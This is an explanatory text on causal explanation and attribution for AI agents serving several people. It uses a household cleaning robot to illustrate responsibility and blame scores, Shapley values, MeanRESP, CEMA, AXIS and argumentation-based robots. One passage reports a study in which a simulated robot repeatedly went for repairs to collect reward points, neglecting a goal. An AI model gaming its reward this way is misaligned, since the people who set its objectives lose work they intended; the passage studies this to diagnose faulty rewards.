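Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a score. The *responsibility* of a cause is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one alters the outcome. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others must switch before one supporter's vote can change the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. People who voted for the loser score 0, as Ana does.

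With three housemates, Ben and Cal each have responsibility 1. After Dee joins, Ben, Cal and Dee each have 1/2. These scores are not shares of a total, since Ben's and Cal's add up to 2 and the eleven voters' add up to 11/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it is always between 0 and 1. A robot should therefore not present it as a percentage.

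Responsibility also doesn't mean fault, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done. They define a separate score, *blame*, as the responsibility a person could have expected to have, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if nobody knows which rifle has it, each has a blame of 1/10.

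Ben might have thought Cal was as likely to care about the price of power as not. In that case, Ben's blame is 1/2, because the robot would have cleaned at 7 am despite his request if Cal had not cared. Even this blame is not a moral judgment, since there is nothing wrong with wanting a clean floor. It is therefore better for the robot to tell Ana "the choice depended on what Ben and Cal wanted" than "Ben and Cal were responsible".

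### Averaging over all the groups

Another common measure comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. A member's *Shapley value* is the amount they add on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join (*Shapley Revisited*, 2025).

Take the yes-or-no outcome "2 am beats 7 am", worth 1 if true and 0 if false. With nobody's values counted, the two times tie and the outcome is worth 0. Three housemates can join in six orders:

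- Ana turns a yes into a no in the two orders where she comes second, after either Ben or Cal. Otherwise she changes nothing, so her Shapley value is −2/6, or −1/3.
- Ben turns a no into a yes in the two orders where he comes first and the two where he comes last. His Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3.
- Cal's Shapley value is also 2/3, by the same reasoning.

The general formula, which *MACIE* (2025) uses to explain the behavior of groups of AI agents, is

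φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of people, S runs over every group that does not include person i, and v(S) is the outcome when only the people in S count. The formula requires the outcome for all 2ⁿ groups. Three people form eight groups, but thirty form more than a billion, so *MACIE* samples groups at random when there are many.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
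|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, three housemates | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Shapley value, three housemates | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | – |
| Responsibility, four housemates | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, four housemates | −1/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The measures give different results because they measure different things. A person's responsibility depends on the smallest set of changes to what actually happened that would make that person decisive. The Shapley value also takes into account groups that are nothing like the actual household. Ana's Shapley value of −1/3 comes entirely from imagined cases in which only one of the other two people had a say.

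Responsibility is better for a question about one night, such as whether the robot would have let Ana sleep if Ben had not asked. But it is zero both for someone who opposed the choice and for someone who didn't care, while the Shapley value is negative for the person who opposed it and zero for the person who didn't care. Shapley values also add up to the total outcome. Values for separate outcomes can be summed, so the household could total them over a month to see whose wishes usually prevail.

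If the outcome is the margin in points instead of a yes or no, each person's Shapley value is their gain or loss, because they add the same number of points to the margin no matter who joined before them. So for a robot that adds up values, a list of gains and losses is already a Shapley attribution.

Both measures depend on the foil. If Ana had asked about 9 pm, where the price of power decided the choice, Cal would score 1 on both, and Ana and Ben would score 0.

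*FunnelAudit* (2026) tests whether auditors investigating a recommender system can use averaged scores to identify the responsible inputs. For questions about why the system had included an item, the input with the highest Shapley score was one of the responsible inputs in at least 96% of cases. The figure was at least 87% for the *Banzhaf score*, which gives every group of inputs the same weight. The paper still concludes that averages cannot establish responsibility for a particular incident, because they include situations in which the actual outcome does not occur.

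The word "responsibility" can also mislead. Some researchers call Shapley values responsibility measures, as *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) does for answers to database queries. A developer who reports a "responsibility score" should say how the program calculates it.

### Weights as causes

The robot's choice also depended on the weight it gave each person. If Ana's weight is w and the others' weights stay at 1, the totals are w + 18 for 2 am and 7w + 10 for 7 am, so the robot switches to 7 am once w exceeds 4/3. It also switches if Ben's or Cal's weight alone falls below 1/2.

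Ana's weight is therefore a cause of the choice with responsibility 1, even though her wishes have responsibility 0. The robot could tell her:

"I would have cleaned at 2 am even if I had ignored what you wanted. But if I had given your wishes a third more weight than the others', 7 am would have tied with 2 am."

The second sentence gives Ana something to raise with her housemates. For instance, they could agree to give her more weight on nights before an exam.

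Responsibility does not measure how large a change is needed. All three weights score 1, although Ana's has to rise by a third and the others have to fall by half. The robot should report the thresholds as well.

The thresholds also depend on how the other weights change. If the household always keeps the total weight at 3, raising Ana's weight means lowering Ben's and Cal's. If theirs fall by equal amounts, the robot switches to 7 am once Ana's weight exceeds 1.2.

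### What it means to remove a wish

So far, removing a person's wishes has meant leaving their values out of the calculation. If the robot adds up everyone's values, giving that person a value of zero for every option has the same effect. But if the robot scored each option by how the worst-off person fares, those zeros would make every option score 0 and it could not choose, so it would have to leave the person out.

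Changing a wish can give a different result from removing it. Removing Ana's values never makes the robot choose 7 am, but raising her value for that time from 7 to 10 does. Her value of only 7 points for 7 am is therefore a cause of the choice, with responsibility 1. The robot could truthfully tell her either that her wishes made no difference or that a stronger wish would have, so it has to say which change it considered.

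Chockler and Halpern show that responsibility scores can depend on whether we allow changes that make no sense. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we allow a case where Billy throws and misses, Suzy's throw has responsibility 1. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, the other change to consider is that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's throw scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern therefore let the modeller say which combinations are allowed.

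In a household, the main difficulty is that wishes can depend on each other. Cal's and Dee's values might both reflect the price of power. Removing one person's wishes while keeping the other's gives each of them a responsibility score of 1/2. But if power had cost the same at 2 am as at 7 am, each would have valued 2 am at 5 points instead of 9, and 7 am would have won by 22 to 20. The low price therefore has a responsibility score of 1. An explanation that mentioned only Cal and Dee would leave out the price, which decided the choice.

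Nashed and colleagues make a similar point about MDPs. Many rewards and probabilities follow from a common rule, such as a single chance of slipping that applies everywhere on a floor. They suggest varying the rule instead of each number separately. This takes far less computation and avoids testing combinations that could never occur.

The scores also depend on what the robot treats as one input. If Cal and Dee were a couple who shared an account, removing that account would change the choice, so the account would have responsibility 1. Ben's wishes would be the same, but his score would fall from 1/2 to 0 because no permitted change to the other inputs would make him decisive. He would score 1/3 under the older definition that Chockler and Halpern use, which permits a set of changes even if making only some of them would alter the choice.

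Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is always relative to a model. They see this as an advantage because it focuses debate on which model is better. For a shared robot, it seems sensible by default to treat each person as one input and list common facts, such as the price of power, separately.

When the robot says "Without Ben's request I would have cleaned at 7 am," it has calculated what it would have done if its other inputs had stayed the same. It can't tell what the housemates would have said in that situation. If Ben had not asked for a clean floor, for example, Cal might have offered to pay for power at 7 am.

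Sometimes an agent can explain a choice by comparing it with a real earlier one. Miller's later *Contrastive Explanation*, which shares its title with Lipton's work, also covers questions about two things that both happened. Ana might ask why the robot cleaned at 7 am last Tuesday but at 2 am today. If Ben had no guests last Tuesday and didn't mind when the robot cleaned then, and nothing else was different, Tuesday shows what the robot does without his request. Miller notes that explainable AI research has largely neglected such questions, although some doctors who use diagnostic software want to see similar patients whose diagnoses differed.

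### Causes in a longer plan

When an agent plans many steps ahead, a reward it expects next week can affect what it does today. Nashed and colleagues trace such influences by turning the calculation that solves an MDP into a structural causal model. They explain an event that includes both the fact, that the policy takes action a in state s, and the foil, action a′, which it does not take.

Two models can help explain an agent's choice. The first keeps the policy fixed and changes *state factors*, the features that make up a state, to show what the agent would have done in a different situation. The second keeps the situation fixed, changes the rewards or probabilities, and recomputes the best policy. Through the Bellman equation, even the rewards and probabilities of distant states can affect the present choice.

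The analysis can be exact if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the agent plans with no limit on the number of steps, states can influence each other in loops. The program then ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps and cuts the links that form loops, so the result is approximate.

This gives four kinds of cause, shown here with examples from the flat:

- **State factors:** Ben's guests are due at eight.
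- **Rewards:** Ben gets 10 points if the floor is clean by then.
- **Transitions:** the floor is more likely to be clean by eight if the robot starts at two. Transitions are the agent's predictions.
- **Values of future states:** the robot expects the guests to arrive to a clean floor.

The robot usually represents people's requests as rewards, but it can also represent them as state factors. For example, it might store Ben's message about his guests as part of the state and apply a general rule that guests need clean floors. To trace a choice to a person, the robot needs a record of who supplied each input, including the state factors.

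*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) lists seven earlier methods. Six could examine only one kind of cause, and one could examine two.

The analysis can also reveal mistakes in the rewards. Nashed and colleagues simulated a robot that could reach four goals and had to stop for repairs. When a repair lost the robot 1 point, the rewards for the first and third goals were both causes of its decision to turn left. When a repair gained it 2 points, only the reward for the third goal was a cause. The robot had started going for repairs repeatedly to collect the points, so the first goal no longer mattered. In a shared flat, if one housemate's requests never appear among the causes of the agent's decisions, the rewards may contain a similar mistake.

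### Scoring causes with MeanRESP

Responsibility treats an input as equally important whether almost any change to it would alter the choice or only one would. Nashed and colleagues' program, MeanRESP, distinguishes the two. For each input, it proceeds as follows:

1. Try every other value the input could have, leaving the rest alone, and find the share of possible values that alter the action.
2. If none does, change one other input in every possible way and repeat the test, counting only changes that do not alter the action by themselves.
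3. If that fails too, change two other inputs, then three, and so on.
4. Average the results for the first number of changes that works, and divide by 1 plus that number.

The program can also test groups of inputs. Suppose the housemates rate each time in whole points from 0 to 10, and the robot stays with 2 am in a tie. The scores for some of their ratings are:

| Rating | Ratings that would have changed the choice | Score |
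|---|---|---|
| Ana's 7 for 7 am | 10 | 1/11 |
| Ben's 5 for 7 am | 8, 9 or 10 | 3/11 |
| Ben's 9 for 2 am | 0 to 6 | 7/11 |

Cal's ratings for these times, and their scores, are the same as Ben's. So the choice was much more sensitive to how strongly Ben and Cal favoured 2 am than to how strongly Ana favoured 7 am. But the scores depend on the range of the scale. If people could give up to 20 points, any rating from 10 to 20 by Ana would have led the agent to choose 7 am, and her score would be 11/21. A developer could make her wishes look more or less important just by choosing the scale.

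Computing exact scores takes too long for large problems because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Nashed and colleagues measured this on a simulated spacecraft landing with up to eight state factors. The exact program slowed sharply as they added factors or possible values, while a version that tries random combinations stayed fast. This version never reports a false cause, because it counts an input only after finding a change that proves its effect. It can miss a cause, but more tries make this less likely. By their formula, the chance of missing a cause with a score of 1/11 is below 1% after 50 tries.

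MeanRESP can also test a neural network by changing its inputs. But a network seldom stores its rewards and predictions in a form people can read, so the test usually reveals only state factors.

When MeanRESP averages over contingencies of every size, its score resembles a Shapley value that gives less weight to situations far from the actual one. Nashed and colleagues state that the Shapley value of a single input is never lower than this score, which holds for inputs that can only help the choice but not for those that count against it. Ana's wishes, for example, have a Shapley value of −1/3 but score 0 by MeanRESP if removal is the only change allowed. The claim also does not hold for plain responsibility, since Ben's responsibility score is 1 and his Shapley value is 2/3.

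Nashed and colleagues compared the methods on 60 situations in each of four simulations: the spacecraft, a taxi, blackjack and motorway driving. The correlation between MeanRESP scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, depending on the simulation and the definition of cause. The lists of top causes differed by about 10–20%. In the taxi simulation, two versions of MeanRESP with different definitions of cause agreed less with each other than either did with Shapley values. An explanation that names only the top two or three causes may depend on which formula the developer chose.

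### Which causes people want to hear about

Nashed and colleagues tested their explanations on people in two online studies of a simulated self-driving car. Every explanation had the form "The car did this because…", followed by one or more causes.

In the first study, 189 people watched three short clips. After each one, they ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal method, one for each kind of cause. The other three came from earlier methods that use rules of thumb. The ranking, from best to worst, was:

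1. Causal explanations that cite state factors, tied with those that cite future states
2. An earlier method that cites state factors
3. Causal explanations that cite rewards, tied with those that cite transitions
4. An earlier method that cites rewards
5. An earlier method that cites transitions

For each kind of cause that both approaches covered, people preferred the causal version, perhaps partly because it was more complete. In one example, the earlier method's explanation was only that the car had moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included the facts that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. The study measured what people thought would be helpful, not whether they understood the car better.

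The kind of cause also mattered, with people ranking the earlier method that cites state factors above the causal explanations that cite rewards. This is awkward for a shared robot, because what people ask for usually enters its calculation as rewards. But the car's rewards were numbers its designers had chosen, and nobody in the study had asked for anything. An explanation like "Because Ben wanted the floor clean" may be much easier to understand than one about a car's reward for changing lanes.

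The second study tested whether people's preferences depend on their role. Some of the 199 participants were told that they were passengers with no control, and the others that they could take over the driving. Each participant saw eight clips, each with one causal explanation, and rated how much the explanation increased their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary.

Passengers and drivers differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations that cite future states (p = 0.005, against a threshold of 0.0125 adjusted for four comparisons). The test does not show which group liked these explanations more. The difference for explanations that cite rewards was not significant (p = 0.06).

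The researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take over after reading each kind of explanation. The drivers were least likely to say yes after explanations that cited state factors and seemed most likely to after those that cited rewards. A household robot that says whose wishes it weighed might likewise prompt people to intervene, which would be good if the weights were wrong.

In both studies, one car explained itself to one person at a time. Nashed and colleagues explicitly excluded robots whose users have conflicting goals, so applying their method to several people's wishes would extend it beyond what these studies tested. No participant learned that another person's request had caused an unwelcome action. Ana might find such an explanation clearer than one about the state of the floor but like it less.

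## Tracing a choice to what the agent predicted

The robot's choice depended on its predictions as well as on what everyone wanted. Ana could agree that the three housemates count equally but object that a 7 am clean usually finishes in time. If she is right, the household's existing rule may require the robot to clean at 7 am.

The robot used four forecasts to compare 2 am with 7 am. It can work out how much each forecast would have to change, with everything else unchanged, to make 7 am the better choice.

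| Forecast | What the robot expected | When 7 am would win |
|---|---|---|
| A 7 am clean finishes by eight | 50% | Above 70% |
| Ana sleeps through a 7 am clean | 70% | Above 90% |
| A 2 am clean finishes by eight | 90% | Below 70% |
| Ana sleeps through a 2 am clean | 10% | Never |

Ten percentage points are worth 1 point in the sum, and 7 am lost by 2 points, so a single forecast would have to move by more than 20 percentage points to change the result. The robot gave Ana a 10% chance of sleeping through a 2 am clean. Even if that chance were zero, 2 am would win by 18 to 17. Ana can see from the 10% what she lost, but disputing it would not get her a different cleaning time, so the robot can leave it out of its reasons. It should tell her how it expected a 7 am clean to affect the floor and her sleep.

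Smaller errors can add up. If the robot was 10 percentage points too pessimistic about both the floor and Ana's sleep at 7 am, the two times would tie. The chance of waking her at 2 am can also matter in combination with another forecast. If a 7 am clean were 65% likely to finish, 2 am would still win by 19 to 18.5, but it would lose if the 2 am clean were also certain to wake Ana. The forecast of waking her at 2 am therefore has a responsibility of 1/2, while the other three forecasts each have 1.

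### Comparing expected consequences

An agent can include its forecasts in an explanation by simulating both options and reporting how the results differ. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Train classifiers that translate the agent's raw data into terms a person would use, such as "next to the monster".
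2. Turn the person's question into an alternative policy, by adding a bonus to the value of the actions the person suggested. The bonus fades further from the present situation, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behavior.
3. Simulate both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model of what each action leads to.
4. Report the consequences that occur under one policy but not under the other.

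In one example, an agent crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. Someone might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up.

When an action's results are uncertain, the program can follow the most probable path. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* criticizes this because it can ignore much of what might happen. Suppose a 7 am clean had a 51% chance of finishing by eight. On the most probable path, the floor would be clean by eight whether the robot started at 2 am or 7 am. The comparison would therefore leave out Ben's guests, even though the robot would have chosen 7 am if it had not counted Ben's loss.

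In a pilot study, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave a lot of information. The study did not test whether these explanations improved people's understanding of the agent. The best next move in the grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial.

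*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* instead estimates how likely each event is at each future step. In one test, a simulated taxi had a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic whenever it moved. With 10 units of fuel, it would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and finish the trip after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and finish much later. Comparing the two forecasts shows the fuel level at which the taxi changes its plan and why it might still refuel if it starts with 10 units.

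*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler method by Cruz and colleagues, in which the agent gives the probability that an action will lead to success. A shared robot would need a separate probability for each person, because the same night can be a success for Ben and a failure for Ana.

### Following the chain from action to goal

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an *action influence model* to explain how an action produces its results, which comparing the results does not do. This is a structural causal model drawn as a graph, in which each arrow represents the effect of one variable on another when the agent takes a particular action. A person draws the arrows, and the program learns the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

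The program explains why the agent acted by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. It keeps only the first and last links of the chain, which give the immediate effect and the goal. To explain why the agent did not do something else, it works out when the alternative would have been best and compares those conditions with the actual ones.

The main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose someone asks why it built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the program calculates that it would have three in a situation where a barracks was the better choice. The answer is that the agent is adding depots so that it can eventually destroy more enemy units and buildings.

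The researchers tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game, and those who received explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
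| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

People given the basic causal chain scored significantly higher than people given no explanation, and higher than people given the list of variables. People given the detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

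The agents in this work are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions work well without learning to predict what those actions lead to. The predictions in the explanation therefore come from a separate model. Madumal and colleagues checked that model by using it to predict what the agent would do next. It was right up to 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker. Even when such a model predicts well, an explanation based on it can credit the agent with predictions the agent never made.

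The method also depends on the person who draws the arrows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes that step by learning the arrows from data, but it still needs a list of variables. If nobody listed noise in the flat as a variable, the robot could not explain that noise wakes Ana.

### Predicting what others will do

Some forecasts are about how other people will behave, such as when Ben's guests will arrive. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a program called CEMA for such cases and tested it on simulated self-driving cars. It needs no causal graph, only a model that can simulate what might happen next. To explain an action, it does the following:

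1. Go back to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate 100 ways events could have continued, with the other vehicles heading for different places.
3. Compare the car's rewards in the runs where it takes the action with its rewards in the other runs. The largest difference shows the purpose of the action.
4. Find which behavior by other vehicles best predicts whether the car takes the action. This shows what the car was reacting to.

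In one scenario, a car changed lanes after another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed down. According to CEMA's analysis, the car did so to arrive sooner and in response to a slower vehicle that was braking to turn right.

CEMA's explanations agreed with experts' explanations in all four scenarios. It still found the main causes in a version of the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles. When the researchers made its predictions of other vehicles' behavior steadily less accurate, the importance it gave to each cause hardly changed. This is useful when predictions are poor, but it also means that a stable explanation is not evidence that the predictions behind it are accurate.

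For comparison, the researchers asked 54 people to explain the cars' behavior in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, not a significant difference. The gap was a significant 0.22 points among raters who weren't told which explanations were CEMA's. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave slightly higher ratings than people who answered them before. Everyone read a mixture, so CEMA's explanations may not have caused the whole increase.

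CEMA samples its alternatives at random, whereas a later program, AXIS, has a language model choose which ones to try. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model four commands for a driving simulator. It can add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a chosen moment onward, or check what one was doing. The model drafts an explanation after each simulation and can run up to ten simulations before writing the final version.

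In one version of the lane-change scenario, a language model without the simulator guessed that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space. A model using AXIS could remove that vehicle from the simulation, and the car then stayed in its lane. The model correctly inferred that the car had changed lanes to avoid being slowed down.

The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations and used them to predict each car's goal and next action. Compared with the same models working without a simulator, AXIS had these effects:

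- **Correctness:** scores rose for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale.
- **Predicting the goal:** accuracy rose for four models and stayed the same for one.
- **Predicting the next action:** accuracy rose for two models and fell for three.
- **Preference:** scores rose for two models and fell for three.

The results probably overstate how correct AXIS's explanations are. For each question, the researchers counted only the AXIS draft with the best combined score for correctness and preference, while a model without the simulator had one attempt. Also, no people judged the explanations.

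AXIS also had trouble with drivers who behaved irrationally. The language models seemed to assume that everyone followed the rules of the road, so they never tested what would happen if somebody broke them. They handled hidden vehicles badly too. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A household version could fail similarly by never testing what would happen if Ben's guests came an hour late.

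### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose a 7 am clean would really finish by eight 80% of the time. Cleaning at 7 am would then be worth 20 points and cleaning at 2 am only 19, so the robot made the wrong choice by the household's rule. It could still explain that choice faithfully by telling Ana, "I expected a 7 am clean to finish by eight only half the time." But if it told her that 7 am cleans finish by eight only half the time, its statement would be false. The robot should therefore present its forecasts as expectations rather than facts.

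An explanation can also reveal the mistake. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained a program to generate pictures of what the surroundings should have looked like for an agent to take the action a person wanted. They tested it with agents that had trained to make coffee in a simple video game world that never changed. To make the agents fail, they then moved, blocked or removed an object.

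Seventy people watched recordings of the failures and tried to identify what had changed. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the recording and ordinary snapshots. The hardest change to identify was the removal of an object the recipe did not need, with 27% identifying it with the pictures and 3% without. The pictures showed what the agent predicted, so people could compare that with what was really there.

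Tracing a choice to a prediction only works if the explanation contains the agent's own expectations. Singh and colleagues therefore trained their program on the same data as the agent. It may be possible to infer a model-free agent's expectations from its behavior. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if an agent can pursue many different goals, its policy determines the probability of each result of an action to within a bounded error.

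In the proof, the agent chooses between goals. In the flat, someone might ask the robot to do ten 7 am cleans and choose one of two goals, finishing by eight at most k times or finishing by eight more than k times. The value of k at which the robot switches goals shows roughly how likely it thinks each clean is to finish by eight. A robot trained only to follow one cleaning objective could not take this test.

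Not every wrong prediction affects the agent's choice. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added errors to its predictions, either about things it needed or about irrelevant details, such as a colored light. Two versions had almost the same total error, but the version with errors about irrelevant details succeeded 97% of the time, while the other succeeded only 37% of the time. Errors about the agent's position did no harm until they were large enough to put it in the wrong square.

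Errors in the robot's forecasts about Ana's sleep at 2 am are also harmless on their own. But which errors matter depends on which options are being compared. If someone asked why the robot did not clean at 9 pm, the important forecast would be that Ana had a 20% chance of sleeping through it, because 9 pm would be a better choice than 2 am if that chance were above 60%.

Contrastive explanations depend on the agent's predictions about actions it didn't choose, which are often its least reliable. In the taxi simulation, the predicted probabilities were typically off by at most about 2 percentage points. But for five of the six kinds of event, the largest error was greater for actions the taxi would not have chosen. For one kind of event, it reached 78 percentage points, compared with 28 for actions the taxi would have chosen.

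In a household, such errors can also last. If the robot always cleans at 2 am, it learns how often those cleans finish on time but gets no new evidence about 7 am. It could go on for years predicting that a 7 am clean has only a 50% chance of finishing on time, and giving Ana that as its reason. When she disputes the forecast, the robot could try a few 7 am cleans on days when Ben has no guests.

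Some mistakes involve things the robot never modeled. If it knocks over a lamp, it can't point to a wrong forecast, and it should say that it never predicted anything about lamps. Baier and colleagues list how to account for such events as an open question in explaining sequential decisions.

### Telling people the probabilities

The robot's explanation is clearer if it gives the chance of finishing a 7 am clean as a percentage, though "not very likely" might seem friendlier. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people differ widely in how they understand such words. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. The robot would have cleaned at 7 am if the chance of finishing had been above 70%, so these two people could disagree about whether a "likely" finish would have been enough.

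Defining the words in a separate table helps only a little. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research on the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers often interpreted the terms differently from their official definitions, and giving them the definitions reduced the mismatch only slightly. They also took terms for high probabilities to mean something lower than intended, and terms for low probabilities something higher. If the robot used words for a 90% chance and a 10% chance, Ana might therefore think the two chances were closer together than they are.

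*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* recommends using numbers to give the probability of a specific outcome, such as rain tomorrow. But people commonly prefer words, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*. One format they tested gives both, with the numbers in brackets right after the words, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

People can still be misled by a probability if they treat it as a promise. If the robot gives a 90% chance of a clean floor and the floor is dirty the next morning, the forecast may still have been good. Five dirty floors in ten mornings with that forecast would be stronger evidence of a problem, because if the forecast were right and the mornings were independent, five or more would happen only about once in 600 such periods. The robot should therefore keep a record of its forecasts and results that the housemates can check.

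For Ana, the robot could give the forecasts that mattered together with the points at which they would have changed its choice:

"I estimated a 50% chance that a 7 am clean would finish before the guests arrived. If I had thought the chance was above 70%, I would have cleaned then. I also estimated a 70% chance that you would sleep through it, and I would have chosen 7 am if that had been above 90%."

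Ana can now challenge two forecasts, but the evidence for one is harder to check. She might exaggerate how soundly she sleeps at seven, and her housemates would find it hard to contradict her, whereas anyone in the flat can see whether the floor is clean at eight.

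## Reasons drawn from arguments and agreed principles

The cleaning robot calculates with numbers and has to translate them into reasons when somebody asks. Other agents decide by collecting arguments for and against each option and working out which ones prevail. They can explain a choice by citing the arguments that led to it.

Arguments and the relations between them form an *argumentation framework*. In the simplest kind, the only relation is that one argument attacks another. The agent accepts an argument if it rejects every argument that attacks that one. For example, Ana's need for sleep is an argument against cleaning at 2 am. If the robot learned that she was away for the night, it would reject this argument, because her absence attacks it. But two arguments often attack each other, and then the agent needs some other way to choose between them.

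### Giving arguments a strength

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) solves this by giving each argument a number. The robot in the paper tests older people for frailty, for instance by checking their balance. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the care recipient may disagree about whether to repeat it, and the robot has to decide.

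Each argument has a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the robot considers any other argument. Other arguments can support or attack it. Some arguments come from the two people and others from what the robot observes. The options "repeat" and "don't repeat" are arguments too. They start with equal base scores, and the robot chooses whichever ends up stronger.

To find an argument's final strength, the robot adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts the strengths of its attackers. If the result is E and the base score is τ, then:

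strength = τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive

strength = τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) when E is zero or negative

For example, an argument might have a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.4. Then E is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so E² / (1 + E²) is 0.16 / 1.16, or about 0.14. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.57.

In one of the paper's examples, the caregiver gives two arguments for repeating a test, and the care recipient argues against it because of a lack of time. With every base score at 0.5, "repeat" reaches 0.6 and "don't repeat" falls to 0.4. Then the care recipient loses balance during a test. This supports a new argument, the risk of falling, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. "Repeat" drops to 0.495 and "don't repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot changes its decision.

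In this case study, the formula matters less than it seems to, because the two options start out equal and every argument that bears directly on them helps one exactly as much as it hurts the other. The robot therefore always chooses the option whose direct arguments have the greater total strength. Unlike the cleaning robot, which adds up people's values, this robot adds up arguments, so a person with more arguments has more influence.

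The result also depends on where an argument is placed in the framework. Suppose the flat used this method to choose between 2 am and 7 am, and each housemate gave one argument with a base score of 0.5. Ben's argument about his guests and Cal's about cheap power support 2 am, and Ana's about her sleep supports 7 am, so 2 am wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Ana then mentions that she has an exam the next day. If the robot treats the exam as support for her argument about sleep, 2 am still wins, with a strength of 0.57, but if it treats the exam as a separate argument against 2 am, the two times tie. People could exploit this by splitting one reason into several. In the case study, people choose from a prepared list of arguments, which makes such splitting harder, and Civit and colleagues suggest adding a component to detect manipulation.

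Their robot does not yet explain its decisions, but they calculate how much each relation between arguments contributes to the result. When the caregiver wants to repeat a test and every argument for that situation is active, "don't repeat" wins by 0.77 to 0.23. The risk of falling contributes about 0.15 to its strength, the lack of time about 0.14, and each indirect argument about 0.01 or less. A robot could explain itself by naming the largest contributions, but it might leave out the argument that decided the outcome. In the earlier example, the loss of balance only supported another argument, but the options would have tied without it.

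The researchers evaluated the method by calculation, without patients. They tried every combination of active and inactive arguments, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Arguments included | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | All | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Care recipient | All except the risk of falling | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver | All | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
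| Caregiver | All except the risk of falling | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The risk of falling makes the robot cautious. But the percentages do not predict how often a robot in a clinic would refuse to repeat a test, because every combination counts equally, however rare it is. When the care recipient wants to repeat the test, the risk is active in 120 of the 128 combinations, since any one of four observations activates it.

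Civit and colleagues also varied the base score of the risk from 0 to 1. As the score rose, the robot repeated tests less often, until it always refused when the risk was present. Whoever sets this score therefore decides how cautious the robot is.

The paper leaves open where base scores should come from. People could set their own. In another example, a caregiver gives a score of 0.9 to the argument that the waiting room is full, and the care recipient gives 0.7 to the wish for an accurate result. The robot decides not to repeat tests. After some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the first score to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat them. This works if both people are honest, but each could get their way by exaggerating, as Ana could with her values.

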